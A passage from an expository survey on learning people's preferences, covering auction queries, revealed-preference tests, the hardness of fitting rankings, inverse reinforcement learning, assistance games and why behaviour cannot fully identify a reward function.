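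Each of these buyers has only 21 desired bundles, so a modest number of random examples would be enough to predict most of their answers. In the shoe example, finding the best division is easy, but learning the preferences exactly is hard. In the grid example, learning the preferences approximately is easy but isn't enough to find the best division, which depends on one bundle that random examples would hardly ever reveal.

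### Asking with prices

The usual demand query sets one price per item. According to the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a polynomial number of demand queries can always replace a value query. The reverse is false for many natural kinds of preference, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

Demand queries are especially useful if one person's values simply add up. Suppose Omar's do. The mediator asks him for the value of each item, which takes n value queries, then shows Ruth these values as prices and asks what she would buy. She picks the bundle S with the highest v(S) − price(S). Everything she leaves goes to Omar and is worth its price to him, so the total value is:

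v(S) + price(everything) − price(S)

Since price(everything) is fixed, Ruth's choice also gives the highest total. For 30 items, 31 questions are enough, however complicated Ruth's values are. Blum and colleagues credit this observation to Noam Nisan. But the method leaves the work of comparing bundles to Ruth, who has to find her favourite among a billion bundles to answer one question.

Demand queries of this kind don't solve the grid problem. The first buyer picks the cheapest acceptable bundle. The set of heads contains about half of every row, so it is very unlikely to cost less than the cheapest single row. Blum and colleagues' lower bound on the number of demand queries is still exponential in √n, and is about 25,000 for the 20-by-20 grid.

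Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, get around this by allowing a separate price for every bundle. Their method keeps a provisional model of each person's values. It computes the best division according to the models and prices that would support it, then asks each person whether they would choose their share at those prices. If everyone says yes, the division is the best one and the questions stop. If Ruth names a bundle she would rather buy, the model of her values must be wrong about that bundle or about her share. The method then makes two value queries, one for each, and corrects the model.

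Her answer works like a correction to the proposed model in an equivalence query, so any algorithm that learns values exactly from value and equivalence queries can be turned into a method for dividing goods. If a person's values consist of t desired bundles out of n items, t + 1 equivalence queries and at most tn value queries are enough. When someone points out a bundle that the model undervalues, the learner removes items one at a time, putting back any whose removal lowers the value, until only a desired bundle remains. For Ruth's 40 shoes, this takes 22 equivalence queries and at most 840 value queries instead of 524,288. For the grid, it takes fewer than 8,500 value queries per buyer.

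This doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal's theorem, because t can be exponential in n. If someone values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, a list of their desired bundles has 2ⁿ − 1 entries. A polynomial describes the same person with one term per item, and Lahaie and Parkes also show how to learn such polynomials. But for someone who wants any one item and no more, the list has n entries and the polynomial has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The number of questions therefore depends on whether the learner chose a language that can describe the person's preferences briefly.

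### Learning from receipts

Often the assistant can't ask questions and only has Ruth's old receipts, some of which may contradict each other. Suppose one week bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses for $10. The next week bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and she buys four loaves and two cheeses, again for $10. Each time she could have bought the other week's bundle for only $8. No utility function that increases with the amount of food explains both purchases. With many such contradictions, it can be computationally hard even to find the utility function that explains the most purchases.

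The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no contradictions, some increasing, concave utility function explains all of them. Concave means roughly that extra amounts add less and less value. But a function that fits past purchases need not predict future ones, as Balcan and colleagues point out in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*.

A simple case shows how badly prediction can fail. Suppose bread and cheese always cost $1 each, and Ruth spends her whole budget every week, which is $10.00 at first, then $10.01, then $10.02, and so on. Each week she could afford any earlier week's purchase but no later week's, so her purchases can't reveal contradictory preferences. She might buy eight loaves at $10.00, two at $10.01 and eight again at $10.02. By Afriat's theorem, each such pattern fits some concave utility function. Even a thousand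 receipts wouldn't determine what she would buy with a budget of $10.005.

The fat-shattering dimension measures this kind of freedom for functions that output numbers, as the VC dimension does for yes/no answers. For a margin γ, it is the largest number of inputs to which we can assign thresholds so that, whichever of the inputs we pick, some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold on those and at least γ below it on the rest. In the bread example, we can set the threshold at five loaves for every budget and the margin at three loaves. Every pattern of above and below is then possible for any number of budgets, so the dimension is infinite.

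In 2006, Beigman and Vohra became the first to treat purchases as a learning problem in this sense. They proved the result mentioned earlier, that no finite number of purchases is enough if utility can be any increasing function, or even any increasing concave function. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) reports that they also found the dimension becomes finite if the functions are Lipschitz-continuous, which limits how sharply the functions can change.

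Stronger assumptions give practical bounds. In Balcan and colleagues' simplest case, utility is linear, so each of d goods has a fixed value per unit. The store has one divisible unit of each good, and the buyer buys goods in order of value per dollar until her budget runs out. Learning to predict all but a fraction ε of her purchases takes Θ(d/ε) random observations, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about d²/ε.

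The upper bound holds because about d of the observed purchases are enough to determine the learner's predictions, so the others can be used to test them. A rule built from so few purchases that also predicts hundreds of others correctly is unlikely to be wrong on many future ones. The lower bound holds because a linear buyer can still make about d choices that the learner cannot predict from one another.

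Balcan and colleagues compare four kinds of utility function and four kinds of evidence. In their results below, b is the number of bits needed to write down each parameter, and logarithmic factors are left out:

| Utility function | Random purchases | Purchases at chosen prices and budgets | Values of random bundles | Values of chosen bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Θ(d/ε) | O(bd) | O(d/ε) | O(d) |
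| Piecewise-linear, up to κ segments per good | O(κd/ε) if segment lengths are known | O(bκd) | Unknown | O(bκd) |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | O(d/ε) if ρ is known | O(1) | O(d/ε) if ρ is known | O(d) |
| Leontief | O(1) | O(1) | O(d/ε) | O(d) |

A Leontief buyer wants goods only in fixed proportions. If Ruth wants one part gin to three parts tonic and nothing else, her first purchase reveals the whole recipe. Her value for a bundle is less informative, because it depends only on whichever ingredient runs out first. The reverse is true of a linear buyer. Each purchase shows little more than which goods are above her cutoff for value per dollar, so the learner has to vary the prices to narrow down each good's value one bit at a time.

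CES utilities, U(x) = (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), lie between linear utilities (ρ = 1) and Leontief utilities (the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity). If the buyer takes some but not all of goods j and k, then aⱼ/aₖ = (pⱼ/pₖ)(xⱼ/xₖ)^(1−ρ), where p is the price and x the amount bought. One well-chosen purchase therefore reveals all the weights if ρ is known, and a second purchase at different prices can reveal ρ.

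Linear utilities leave out complements, so a linear model of Ruth would value a left shoe the same with or without the right one. Such a model is still usable if it is roughly correct. Balcan and colleagues show that if the best linear utility mispredicts a fraction η of her purchases, a learner with enough data can get its error down to η + ε, where more data shrinks ε but not η.

Zhang and Conitzer, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who wants at most k goods and values any bundle of up to k goods at the sum of their separate values. They determine almost exactly how many price queries it takes to learn those values, using a form of binary search with deliberately uneven steps.

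Recovering utility numbers is harder than predicting choices. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which a learner ranks the options correctly at every stage but still ends up with a useless utility function. If v is Ruth's true utility function, then v/k plus a constant ranks everything the same way for every k, but as k grows it approaches a function that gives every option the same value. They avoid this by considering gambles for money, where the learner knows that more is better and can fix the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and the largest at 1. With these restrictions, the estimated utilities approach the true ones whenever the estimated preferences do.

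The error can also be bounded when people make mistakes in choosing between pairs of bundles. For Lipschitz-continuous utilities, with d goods and m observations, the bound shrinks like m^(−1/(2d)). Halving the bound takes 4ᵈ times as much data, or about a million times as much for ten goods, though the true error may fall faster than the bound. By comparison, halving the share of mispredicted purchases for a buyer with linear utility takes only about twice as much data.

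### Auctions with a limited number of questions

Governments often sell radio licences in combinatorial auctions, where companies bid on bundles. In the standard format, the combinatorial clock auction, the auctioneer makes a demand query in every round and raises the price of any licence in excess demand. After these rounds, bidders can name their values for additional bundles. Canada's 2014 auction of 700 MHz licences took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

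Machine learning can reduce the number of questions by estimating each bidder's values from the answers so far and using the estimates to choose what to ask next. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) did this with value queries, and *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) with demand queries. Both beat the clock auction in simulations. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, combine the two, asking each bidder 40 demand queries and then 60 value queries. They tested their auction in four simulated spectrum markets and measured the percentage of the best possible total value that each method lost after 100 queries:

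| Simulated market | Demand, then value queries | Value queries only | Demand queries only | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00 | Not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| LSVM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| SRVM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| MRVM | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

MRVM, the most realistic of the four, imitates the 2014 Canadian auction, which raised $5.27 billion. In an auction of that size, two percentage points are worth more than $100 million.

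Demand queries work best at the start because the answers are bundles the bidder wants. When Soumalias and colleagues trained a model on 60 random value queries, it predicted the values of other random bundles well, but its average error was more than four times as large on bundles bidders would choose at some set of prices. A model trained on 40 demand queries and 20 value queries predicted values well for both kinds of bundle.

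However, demand queries alone can fail to find the best allocation. Suppose a bidder would pay $4 million for one licence and $10 million for two identical ones. If both have the same price, she buys two when they cost less than $5 million each and none when they cost more. She never asks for just one, so the auctioneer can't learn what one is worth to her, even if a rival would pay $7 million for the other and giving each bidder one would be best. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions, even infinitely many demand queries can't guarantee much more than half of the best total value. With a value query, the auctioneer can ask her directly what one licence is worth.

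A bidder who buys a bundle at $5 million reveals only that it is worth at least that much to her. When the auction switches to value queries, a bundle whose exact value is known can therefore look better than one that is worth more. To prevent this, Soumalias and colleagues begin the second phase by asking each bidder for the value of the bundle she would currently win. Without this step, the auction lost 7.3 percentage points of efficiency in MRVM when it switched, and it needed 20 value queries to recover.

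These results are compatible with Nisan and Segal's lower bound because the simulated bidders' values follow highly structured economic models. The bidders also answer every question correctly, which real companies may be unable or unwilling to do.

*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) studies how to choose prices so that the auction ends as soon as possible. The auction ends when the prices clear the market, meaning that every bidder gets a bundle she would choose at those prices and any unsold item has a price of zero. An earlier Bayesian method picks the prices that look most likely to clear the market, or come close to it, in the next round. The paper shows that looking only one round ahead can waste many rounds.

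Their smallest example has one item and two bidders, whose values are (2, 1), (4, 3) or (6, 5) with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values. The Bayesian method starts at 5, because the highest pair is the most likely. If that fails, neither bidder wants the item, which would happen with either remaining pair, so the method has to try them in turn. This takes 1.85 rounds on average. A price of 3.5 is less likely to work at first, but if it fails, the auctioneer can tell which pair it is from whether both bidders want the item or neither does. This takes 1.65 rounds on average, and a neural network trained on complete auctions learned this strategy in all five training runs. In a larger version with 1,000 possible pairs, always trying the most likely one takes 334 rounds on average, while halving the possibilities each round takes at most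 10.

In simulated auctions with ten bidders and twelve items, the network's advantage over the Bayesian method was mostly in computing time. Each bidder wanted one bundle, and the auctioneer knew which bundle but not its value. The network cleared 69% to 98% of auctions, depending on the type of market, slightly fewer than the Bayesian method. It also needed more rounds in three of the four types, but the Bayesian method used roughly 300 to 900 times as much computation to choose the prices.

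Most of the remaining failures happened because no set of item prices could clear the market, not because of the choice of questions. This was true of about 28% of auctions in the type of market where Paul Tosta and colleagues' network did worst. The network could not have cleared those auctions with any number of rounds, because they need prices for whole bundles.

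## The computing time needed to fit a preference to someone's answers or actions

Once the assistant has Ruth's answers, it has to compute a ranking or a utility function that fits them. This is quick if the answers are consistent. The assistant finds a restaurant that has never lost a comparison, puts it next in the ranking, crosses out its comparisons and repeats. If every remaining restaurant has lost to another remaining one, the answers contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The procedure takes time proportional to the number of restaurants plus the number of answers, so it can easily handle even millions of answers.

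Fitting numerical weights takes a little more computation. Suppose Ruth's utility is a weighted sum of a restaurant's features, with unknown weights w. If she prefers A to B, then w·(x_A − x_B) ≥ 1, where x_A and x_B list the two restaurants' features and the 1 only sets the scale. Finding weights that satisfy these inequalities is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Fitting a concave utility function to consistent receipts is also a linear programming problem, because the inequalities in Afriat's theorem are linear.

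### Contradictory answers

Suppose Ruth gives five answers about four restaurants:

- bistro over noodle bar
- noodle bar over grill
- grill over bistro
- grill over pizzeria
- pizzeria over bistro

The first three answers form a cycle. A longer cycle runs from the bistro to the noodle bar, the grill, the pizzeria and back to the bistro. If the assistant discards "grill over bistro" to break the short cycle, the longer one remains and the assistant has to discard a second answer. Discarding only "bistro over noodle bar" breaks both cycles and leaves the ranking noodle bar, grill, pizzeria, bistro.

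However, discarding "noodle bar over grill" also breaks both, and gives the ranking grill, pizzeria, bistro, noodle bar. The noodle bar is either her favourite or her least favourite, and more computation on these five answers cannot settle which.

If we draw an arrow for each answer, the task is to remove the fewest arrows so that no cycle remains. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. According to *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011), it stays NP-hard even if each item appears in at most three comparisons.

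NP-hardness matters little for 20 restaurants. The best order of any group of restaurants puts one restaurant last and the others above it in their own best order. The assistant can therefore work out the best order of every group, starting with the smallest, in about 10 million steps. This method takes about 2 × 10¹³ steps for 40 restaurants and is infeasible for 100. Fitting a preference is also easier when there are few contradictions. If only three of 500 answers are wrong, the assistant can try discarding every possible set of three, of which there are about 21 million. If 30 are wrong, there are about 10⁴⁸ sets to try.

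Economists face the same problem with purchase records. The Houtman–Maks index, a popular measure of a shopper's rationality, is the size of the largest set of purchases that contains no contradictions. Computing it involves discarding whole purchases instead of single comparisons. Discarding one purchase can remove many arrows at once, because each purchase shows that Ruth preferred what she bought to everything else she could afford.

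Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that computing this index is NP-hard. They start from another NP-hard problem, which we can picture as picking the largest possible group of party guests who are all strangers to each other. Their proof turns guest i into a purchase in week i, when Ruth buys one unit of good i for $1. That week, every other good j costs almost nothing if guests i and j know each other and $2 if they don't. If they know each other, Ruth could have afforded good j when she bought good i and vice versa, so the two purchases contradict each other. If they are strangers, she couldn't have afforded either swap. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest set of strangers.

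Approximating the index is no easier. If a fast method could always find a consistent set that was at least some fixed fraction of the size of the largest one, even 1%, then P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. But the proof needs as many goods as purchases, so it doesn't show that the index is hard to compute for a shopper who buys only a few kinds of goods.

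Other measures of consistency are easy to compute. Afriat's efficiency index allows for small mistakes by counting a purchase as a sign of preference over another bundle only if the other bundle was much cheaper. In each of Ruth's contradictory weeks of bread and cheese, she spent $10 when she could have bought the other week's bundle for $8. The contradiction disappears if we only count bundles that cost less than 80% of what she spent, so her index is 0.8. Cherchye and colleagues compute the index by sorting all the cost ratios and running a binary search, checking for cycles at each step. For n purchases, this takes time on the order of n² log n. Computing an index proposed by the economist Hal Varian, which lets the percentage differ between purchases, is NP-hard again.

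### Beating a random order

Since finding the best ranking is hard, the assistant might settle for a good one. It can easily find a ranking that agrees with at least half of the answers by taking any order or its reverse, because every answer agrees with one of the two. If the answers connect all the restaurants and no pair appears twice, some ranking of n restaurants agrees with at least (n − 1)/4 more answers than half, by a bound described in *Exploiting Spanning Trees for Directed Acyclicity* (2026). For 100 answers about 20 restaurants, that means at least 55.

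Guruswami and colleagues proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard in the worst case to find a ranking that agrees with noticeably more than half of the answers. For example, even if some ranking agrees with 99% of the answers, finding one that agrees with more than 51% is NP-hard. Under the same conjecture, it is also NP-hard to guarantee that the number of discarded answers is within any fixed multiple, such as ten times, of the minimum.

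A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of k labels. Each condition links two variables, and for any label of one, exactly one label of the other satisfies it (for example, "y is three more than x, counting in a circle"). If some labelling satisfies every condition, it is easy to find, because choosing one variable's label determines the labels of all the variables connected to it. The unique games conjecture states that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labelling satisfies nearly all the conditions from puzzles where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them.

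To connect these puzzles to rankings, suppose that restaurants have R features, each rated from 1 to m, with one restaurant for every combination of ratings. Guruswami and colleagues construct a set of comparisons so that ranking the restaurants by any single feature agrees with nearly all the comparisons, but a ranking that no single feature influences much agrees with only about half.

They then replace each variable of a unique game with a copy of these restaurants, whose R features stand for the variable's possible labels. A ranking that agrees with clearly more than half of the comparisons must depend heavily on particular features in many of the copies. Those features give labels that satisfy a substantial fraction of the puzzle's conditions. So a fast method for finding such rankings would also distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

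On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that it comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. With the conjecture proved, Guruswami and colleagues' theorem implies that beating a random order in the worst case is NP-hard. An earlier theorem that didn't need the conjecture had ruled out only guarantees above two-thirds of the best possible agreement. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, though, and Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's results brings a proof closer.

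Other types of question have the same problem. If Ruth picks her favourite from three restaurants at a time, a random order agrees with a third of her answers on average. Guruswami and colleagues' theorem also covers these questions, and all others about the relative order of a fixed number of items. For all of them, guaranteeing noticeably more agreement than a random order achieves is NP-hard. Sparse data can be easier to fit. If each restaurant appears in at most three comparisons, an earlier algorithm guarantees at least 8/9 of the best possible agreement.

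Fitting feature weights to contradictory answers is also hard. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that many machine learning problems are like this, easy if the learner's model contains the truth and intractable if it doesn't. They study a compromise in which each hypothesis describes only part of how the world responds to the learner's actions, and an adversary chooses the rest. For one class of linear hypotheses, their learner runs in polynomial time and its total regret after T rounds grows only like √T. Regret is the shortfall from the reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Several small generalizations of this class make the problem NP-hard, so it seems the assumptions can't be relaxed much further.

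### Complete comparisons and random mistakes

The hard sets of comparisons are carefully constructed, and most pairs in them are missing. If Ruth has compared every pair, finding the best ranking is still NP-hard, but approximating it is easy. The assistant can pick a restaurant at random, put those she prefers to it above and the others below, then repeat this within each group. Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that the resulting ranking contradicts, on average, at most three times as many of her answers as the best ranking does.

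Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), in *How to Rank with Few Errors*, reduced the factor of three to 1 + ε for any ε above zero. Their method is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for any fixed ε its running time is polynomial in the number of restaurants. The running time grows very quickly as ε shrinks. The method also needs an answer for every pair of restaurants, so Ruth has to spend a lot of her own time answering questions to save computing time.

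The computation is also easier if her mistakes are random. Suppose she compares all 190 pairs of 20 restaurants and gets each answer wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A restaurant ten places higher than another in her true ranking then wins eight more comparisons on average, which is more than four standard deviations of the difference in wins. Counting wins therefore almost always puts the two in the right order. Only restaurants close together in the ranking need more careful treatment.

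*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2008) gives an algorithm for finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. For any fixed error rate, it succeeds with high probability in time polynomial in the number of items, but the exponent is large when the answers are barely more accurate than coin flips.

A third way to make fitting easy is to change what counts as a good fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the assistant looks for the rewards that make Ruth's actual answers most probable. The logarithm of the answers' probability is a concave function of the rewards, so any local maximum is also a global one, and a method that keeps moving uphill will approach the best value.

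For the five contradictory answers above, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for the grill, 0 for the noodle bar and the pizzeria, and −0.53 for the bistro. This ranking contradicts two of Ruth's answers, although other rankings contradict only one. Under this model, a ranking that contradicts two answers about restaurants with similar rewards can be more plausible than one that contradicts a single answer about restaurants with very different rewards. The model also handles the ambiguity about the noodle bar differently, by placing it in the middle.

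The guarantee holds for rewards that are free numbers or weighted sums of known features, but not for a reward model that is a large neural network, because the likelihood is not a concave function of the network's weights.

### Inferring goals from actions

If Ruth makes her own bookings, each action depends partly on what she expects to happen later. Ng and Russell (2000) showed how to deal with this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the learner knows the MDP and the person's policy. Let r be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state, let P be the table of probabilities of moving between states under her policy, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The long-run values V of the states satisfy V = r + γPV, so

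V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Every value is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Her policy is optimal if, in each state, no other action leads to states with a higher expected value. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in r, so linear programming can find rewards that explain her behaviour. Zero reward everywhere also satisfies all the inequalities, so Ng and Russell add an objective that favours rewards under which the other actions would be clearly worse.

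The computing time is polynomial in the number of states, but even a problem with a short description can have too many states for the computation to be practical. If a state consists of the day of the week, which of 20 restaurants she visited last and one of 50 budget levels, there are 7,000 states. With 19 alternative bookings in each, the program has 133,000 inequalities, which is manageable. If her enjoyment also depends on which restaurants she has visited in the past month, each restaurant adds a yes/no feature, and the number of states rises to 7.3 billion.

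Avoiding the list doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Even when the reward function is known, finding the best policy from a short description of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. Practical methods need further structure, such as features that affect each other only in small groups.

Psychologists use a related model, Bayesian inverse planning, to explain how people work out each other's goals. The observer updates the probability of each possible goal by Bayes' rule:

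P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

Comparing ten possible goals takes ten calculations, if the observer can quickly calculate how likely the person's actions are under each one. But if a goal is a combination of 30 things that the person may or may not want, there are more than a billion possible goals.

People often recognize someone's goal almost immediately, even though Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, even to approximate. In *A Computational-Level Explanation of the Speed of Goal Inference* (2013), Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model can still describe human goal inference if everyday situations satisfy restrictions that make the calculation tractable. Having few possible goals can help if the links between goals and actions are also simple enough. Such explanations are testable, because people should become slow or unreliable in situations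 where the restrictions fail.

### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant usually just observes the person. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

The person may then have a reason to teach the assistant. Suppose Ruth books Monday's dinner and the assistant books the next six, without knowing whether she prefers fish or steak. Ruth gets a reward of 9 from a food market that opens only on Mondays and 8 from any fish restaurant. If she goes to the market, the assistant learns nothing and its six bookings average 5 each, so the week's total is 39. If she goes to a fish restaurant, the assistant can book fish for the rest of the week, for a total of 56.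 An assistant that assumed she was thinking only of Monday would wrongly conclude that she likes the fish restaurant more than the market.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that solving such a game amounts to solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker can't see the whole state. Here the decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who knows everything except Ruth's reward function. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives Ruth a rule that assigns one action to each reward function she might have. The best instructions form the best joint strategy for Ruth and the assistant. But with 20 possible reward functions and five actions, the coordinator has 5²⁰ rules to choose from at each step, or about 95 trillion.

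Malik and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that Ruth knows her own reward function. Given the assistant's plan, including its response to each of her possible actions, she can pick her best action without a coordinator. The algorithm can therefore find her best action separately for each reward function, which takes 100 evaluations in this example instead of 95 trillion. The solution is still optimal, and the method can also handle a person who makes mistakes, provided the assistant has a model of them.

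The assistant still has to find a good plan. If Ruth has five possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan may have to cover almost 10 million sequences of her actions. Researchers have since used approximate methods to build assistants for much larger games.

### Limits on the person's own computing time

Ruth has limited computing power too. Finding the best bundle of indivisible goods within a budget is NP-hard, even if a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values. So we might hope to narrow down her preferences by excluding utility functions she couldn't maximize.

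Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that if any utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then one that is easy to maximize explains them too. Ruth's purchases therefore can't rule out that she is maximizing such a function unless they rule out that she is maximizing any utility function.

A simple construction shows why. If her purchases are consistent and she spent her whole budget each time, we can rank them so that each comes above all the others she could have afforded when she made it. We then score any bundle by the highest-ranked past purchase it contains. More goods never lower the score, and the best bundle for a new budget is the highest-ranked past purchase she can afford. This explains every receipt, because any affordable bundle with a higher score would contain a higher-ranked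 purchase that she could also have afforded, which the ranking rules out. But it would predict her future shopping poorly, since it assumes she will only ever buy bundles she has bought before.

Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, finds that computational limits do matter if one considers a rule for all possible choices, with any number of decisions to make at once. The person's choices must maximize expected utility, take only polynomial time and not depend on how the decisions are labelled, and more money must always be better. If P ≠ NP, all this is possible only if the utility function is a sum with one term per decision:

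u(z₁, …, zₙ) = f(z₁) + … + f(zₙ)

Here zᵢ is the money from decision i. Someone with this utility function can consider each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

Suppose Ruth has $100 and there is a 50% chance of rain. She can invest in an umbrella stall, which earns $100 if it rains and loses $80 if it doesn't, or an ice cream stall, which does the reverse. Owning one of each guarantees a profit of $20, while owning two umbrella stalls could lose her $160, which is more than she has. Each stall on its own has the same chances of the same gains and losses, so someone who considers each decision in isolation must accept both pairs or reject both. Anyone who cares about total wealth in the usual cautious way would treat the two pairs differently.

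With many decisions, keeping track of how the risks combine becomes intractable. Camara's main example is an insurance company that must accept or reject a contract from each of n clients. Its utility is the logarithm of a constant plus its total income, and maximizing its expected utility is NP-hard. The proof uses MAX2SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of many variables to satisfy as many two-variable conditions as possible. Roughly, each contract corresponds to a variable and each possible state of the world to a condition.

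Camara has a more general theorem for people whose choices do depend on how the decisions are labelled. It allows some interaction between decisions, but it assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether n yes/no variables can satisfy a list of three-variable conditions takes time exponential in n. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the general theorem needs a new proof, although its conclusion may still be true.

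The practical effect is negligible so far. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem about sums is unaffected because it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

The insurance company can't maximize its true expected utility in polynomial time. It could instead choose consistently by maximizing a simpler utility function, but then anyone inferring its preferences from its choices would learn the simpler function instead of the true one. No such rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected utility as the number of clients grows. A greedy algorithm guarantees half, though its choices don't maximize the expected value of any utility function. The company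 is therefore better off making choices that look irrational, even though it knows its own preferences exactly.

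## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward, even with unlimited data

Suppose the assistant has watched Ruth make her own bookings for so long that it knows exactly how often she picks each restaurant in every situation. It also has unlimited computing time and a correct model of how her wants lead to her choices. It still can't work out her reward function.

Ng and Russell needed an extra objective in their linear program because any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes all policies equally good and so fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another trivial explanation, in which Ruth gets a positive reward for whatever she does in each state and nothing for anything else. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a constant reward is easy to rule out, because someone indifferent would pick every option equally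 often. But other false rewards fit both her mistakes and her best choices.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best policies. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward R(s, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

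where γ is the discount factor. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, this adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to the total reward. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies that start in the same state therefore lose the same amount, and their order doesn't change.

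Suppose there are two places, A and B, and at each step Ruth can stay where she is or move to the other. She gets a reward of 1 whenever she arrives in B, which includes staying there, and γ is 0.9. Her best policy is to go to B and stay, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Now let Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 0:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | −4 |
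| B to B | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 4.5 |

The shaped reward has the same best policy as the true reward, although it seems to describe someone who hates going to B and loves leaving it. From A, going to B and staying there is worth −4 + 9 = 5, while staying in A for ever is worth −5. From B, leaving and coming straight back is worth 9, while staying is worth 10. The two values from B are the same under the true reward.

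### What noisy choices determine

Cao and colleagues study an agent who usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent picks a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is the amount of noise (the inverse of β). Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in the state. The probabilities depend only on differences in Q between those actions, so shaping doesn't change them, as Kang shows in a short proof. Watching how often Ruth errs therefore doesn't help distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

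The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in their equivalent model, shaping is also the only ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for inverse reinforcement learning. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that it leads to state s′. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour and makes v the agent's long-run value:

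r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. So the assistant could calculate Ruth's rewards if it knew v, but her behaviour contains no information about v.

This is because there are more unknown rewards than independent probabilities. The earlier example, with 7,000 states and 20 possible bookings in each, has 140,000 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the 20 bookings in each state add up to one, so only 19 of them are independent, which gives 133,000 independent numbers in total. That leaves 7,000 unknowns, one for each state.

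If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). This describes someone who never thinks about the future, and whose liking for each booking can be read directly from how often she makes it. When Ruth has a cheap, dull dinner on Monday, she may be saving for Friday, or she may simply enjoy dull dinners. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the second explanation.

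The theorem assumes that λ is known. If it isn't, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either, and an unknown pattern of mistakes would add more ambiguity.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. In its setting, the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the remaining rewards lead to the same decision.

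In the summary below, an episode is a complete course of behaviour from a starting state, and a clip is any shorter piece of one. None of this evidence determines the rewards for steps that can never happen, so the summary leaves them out.

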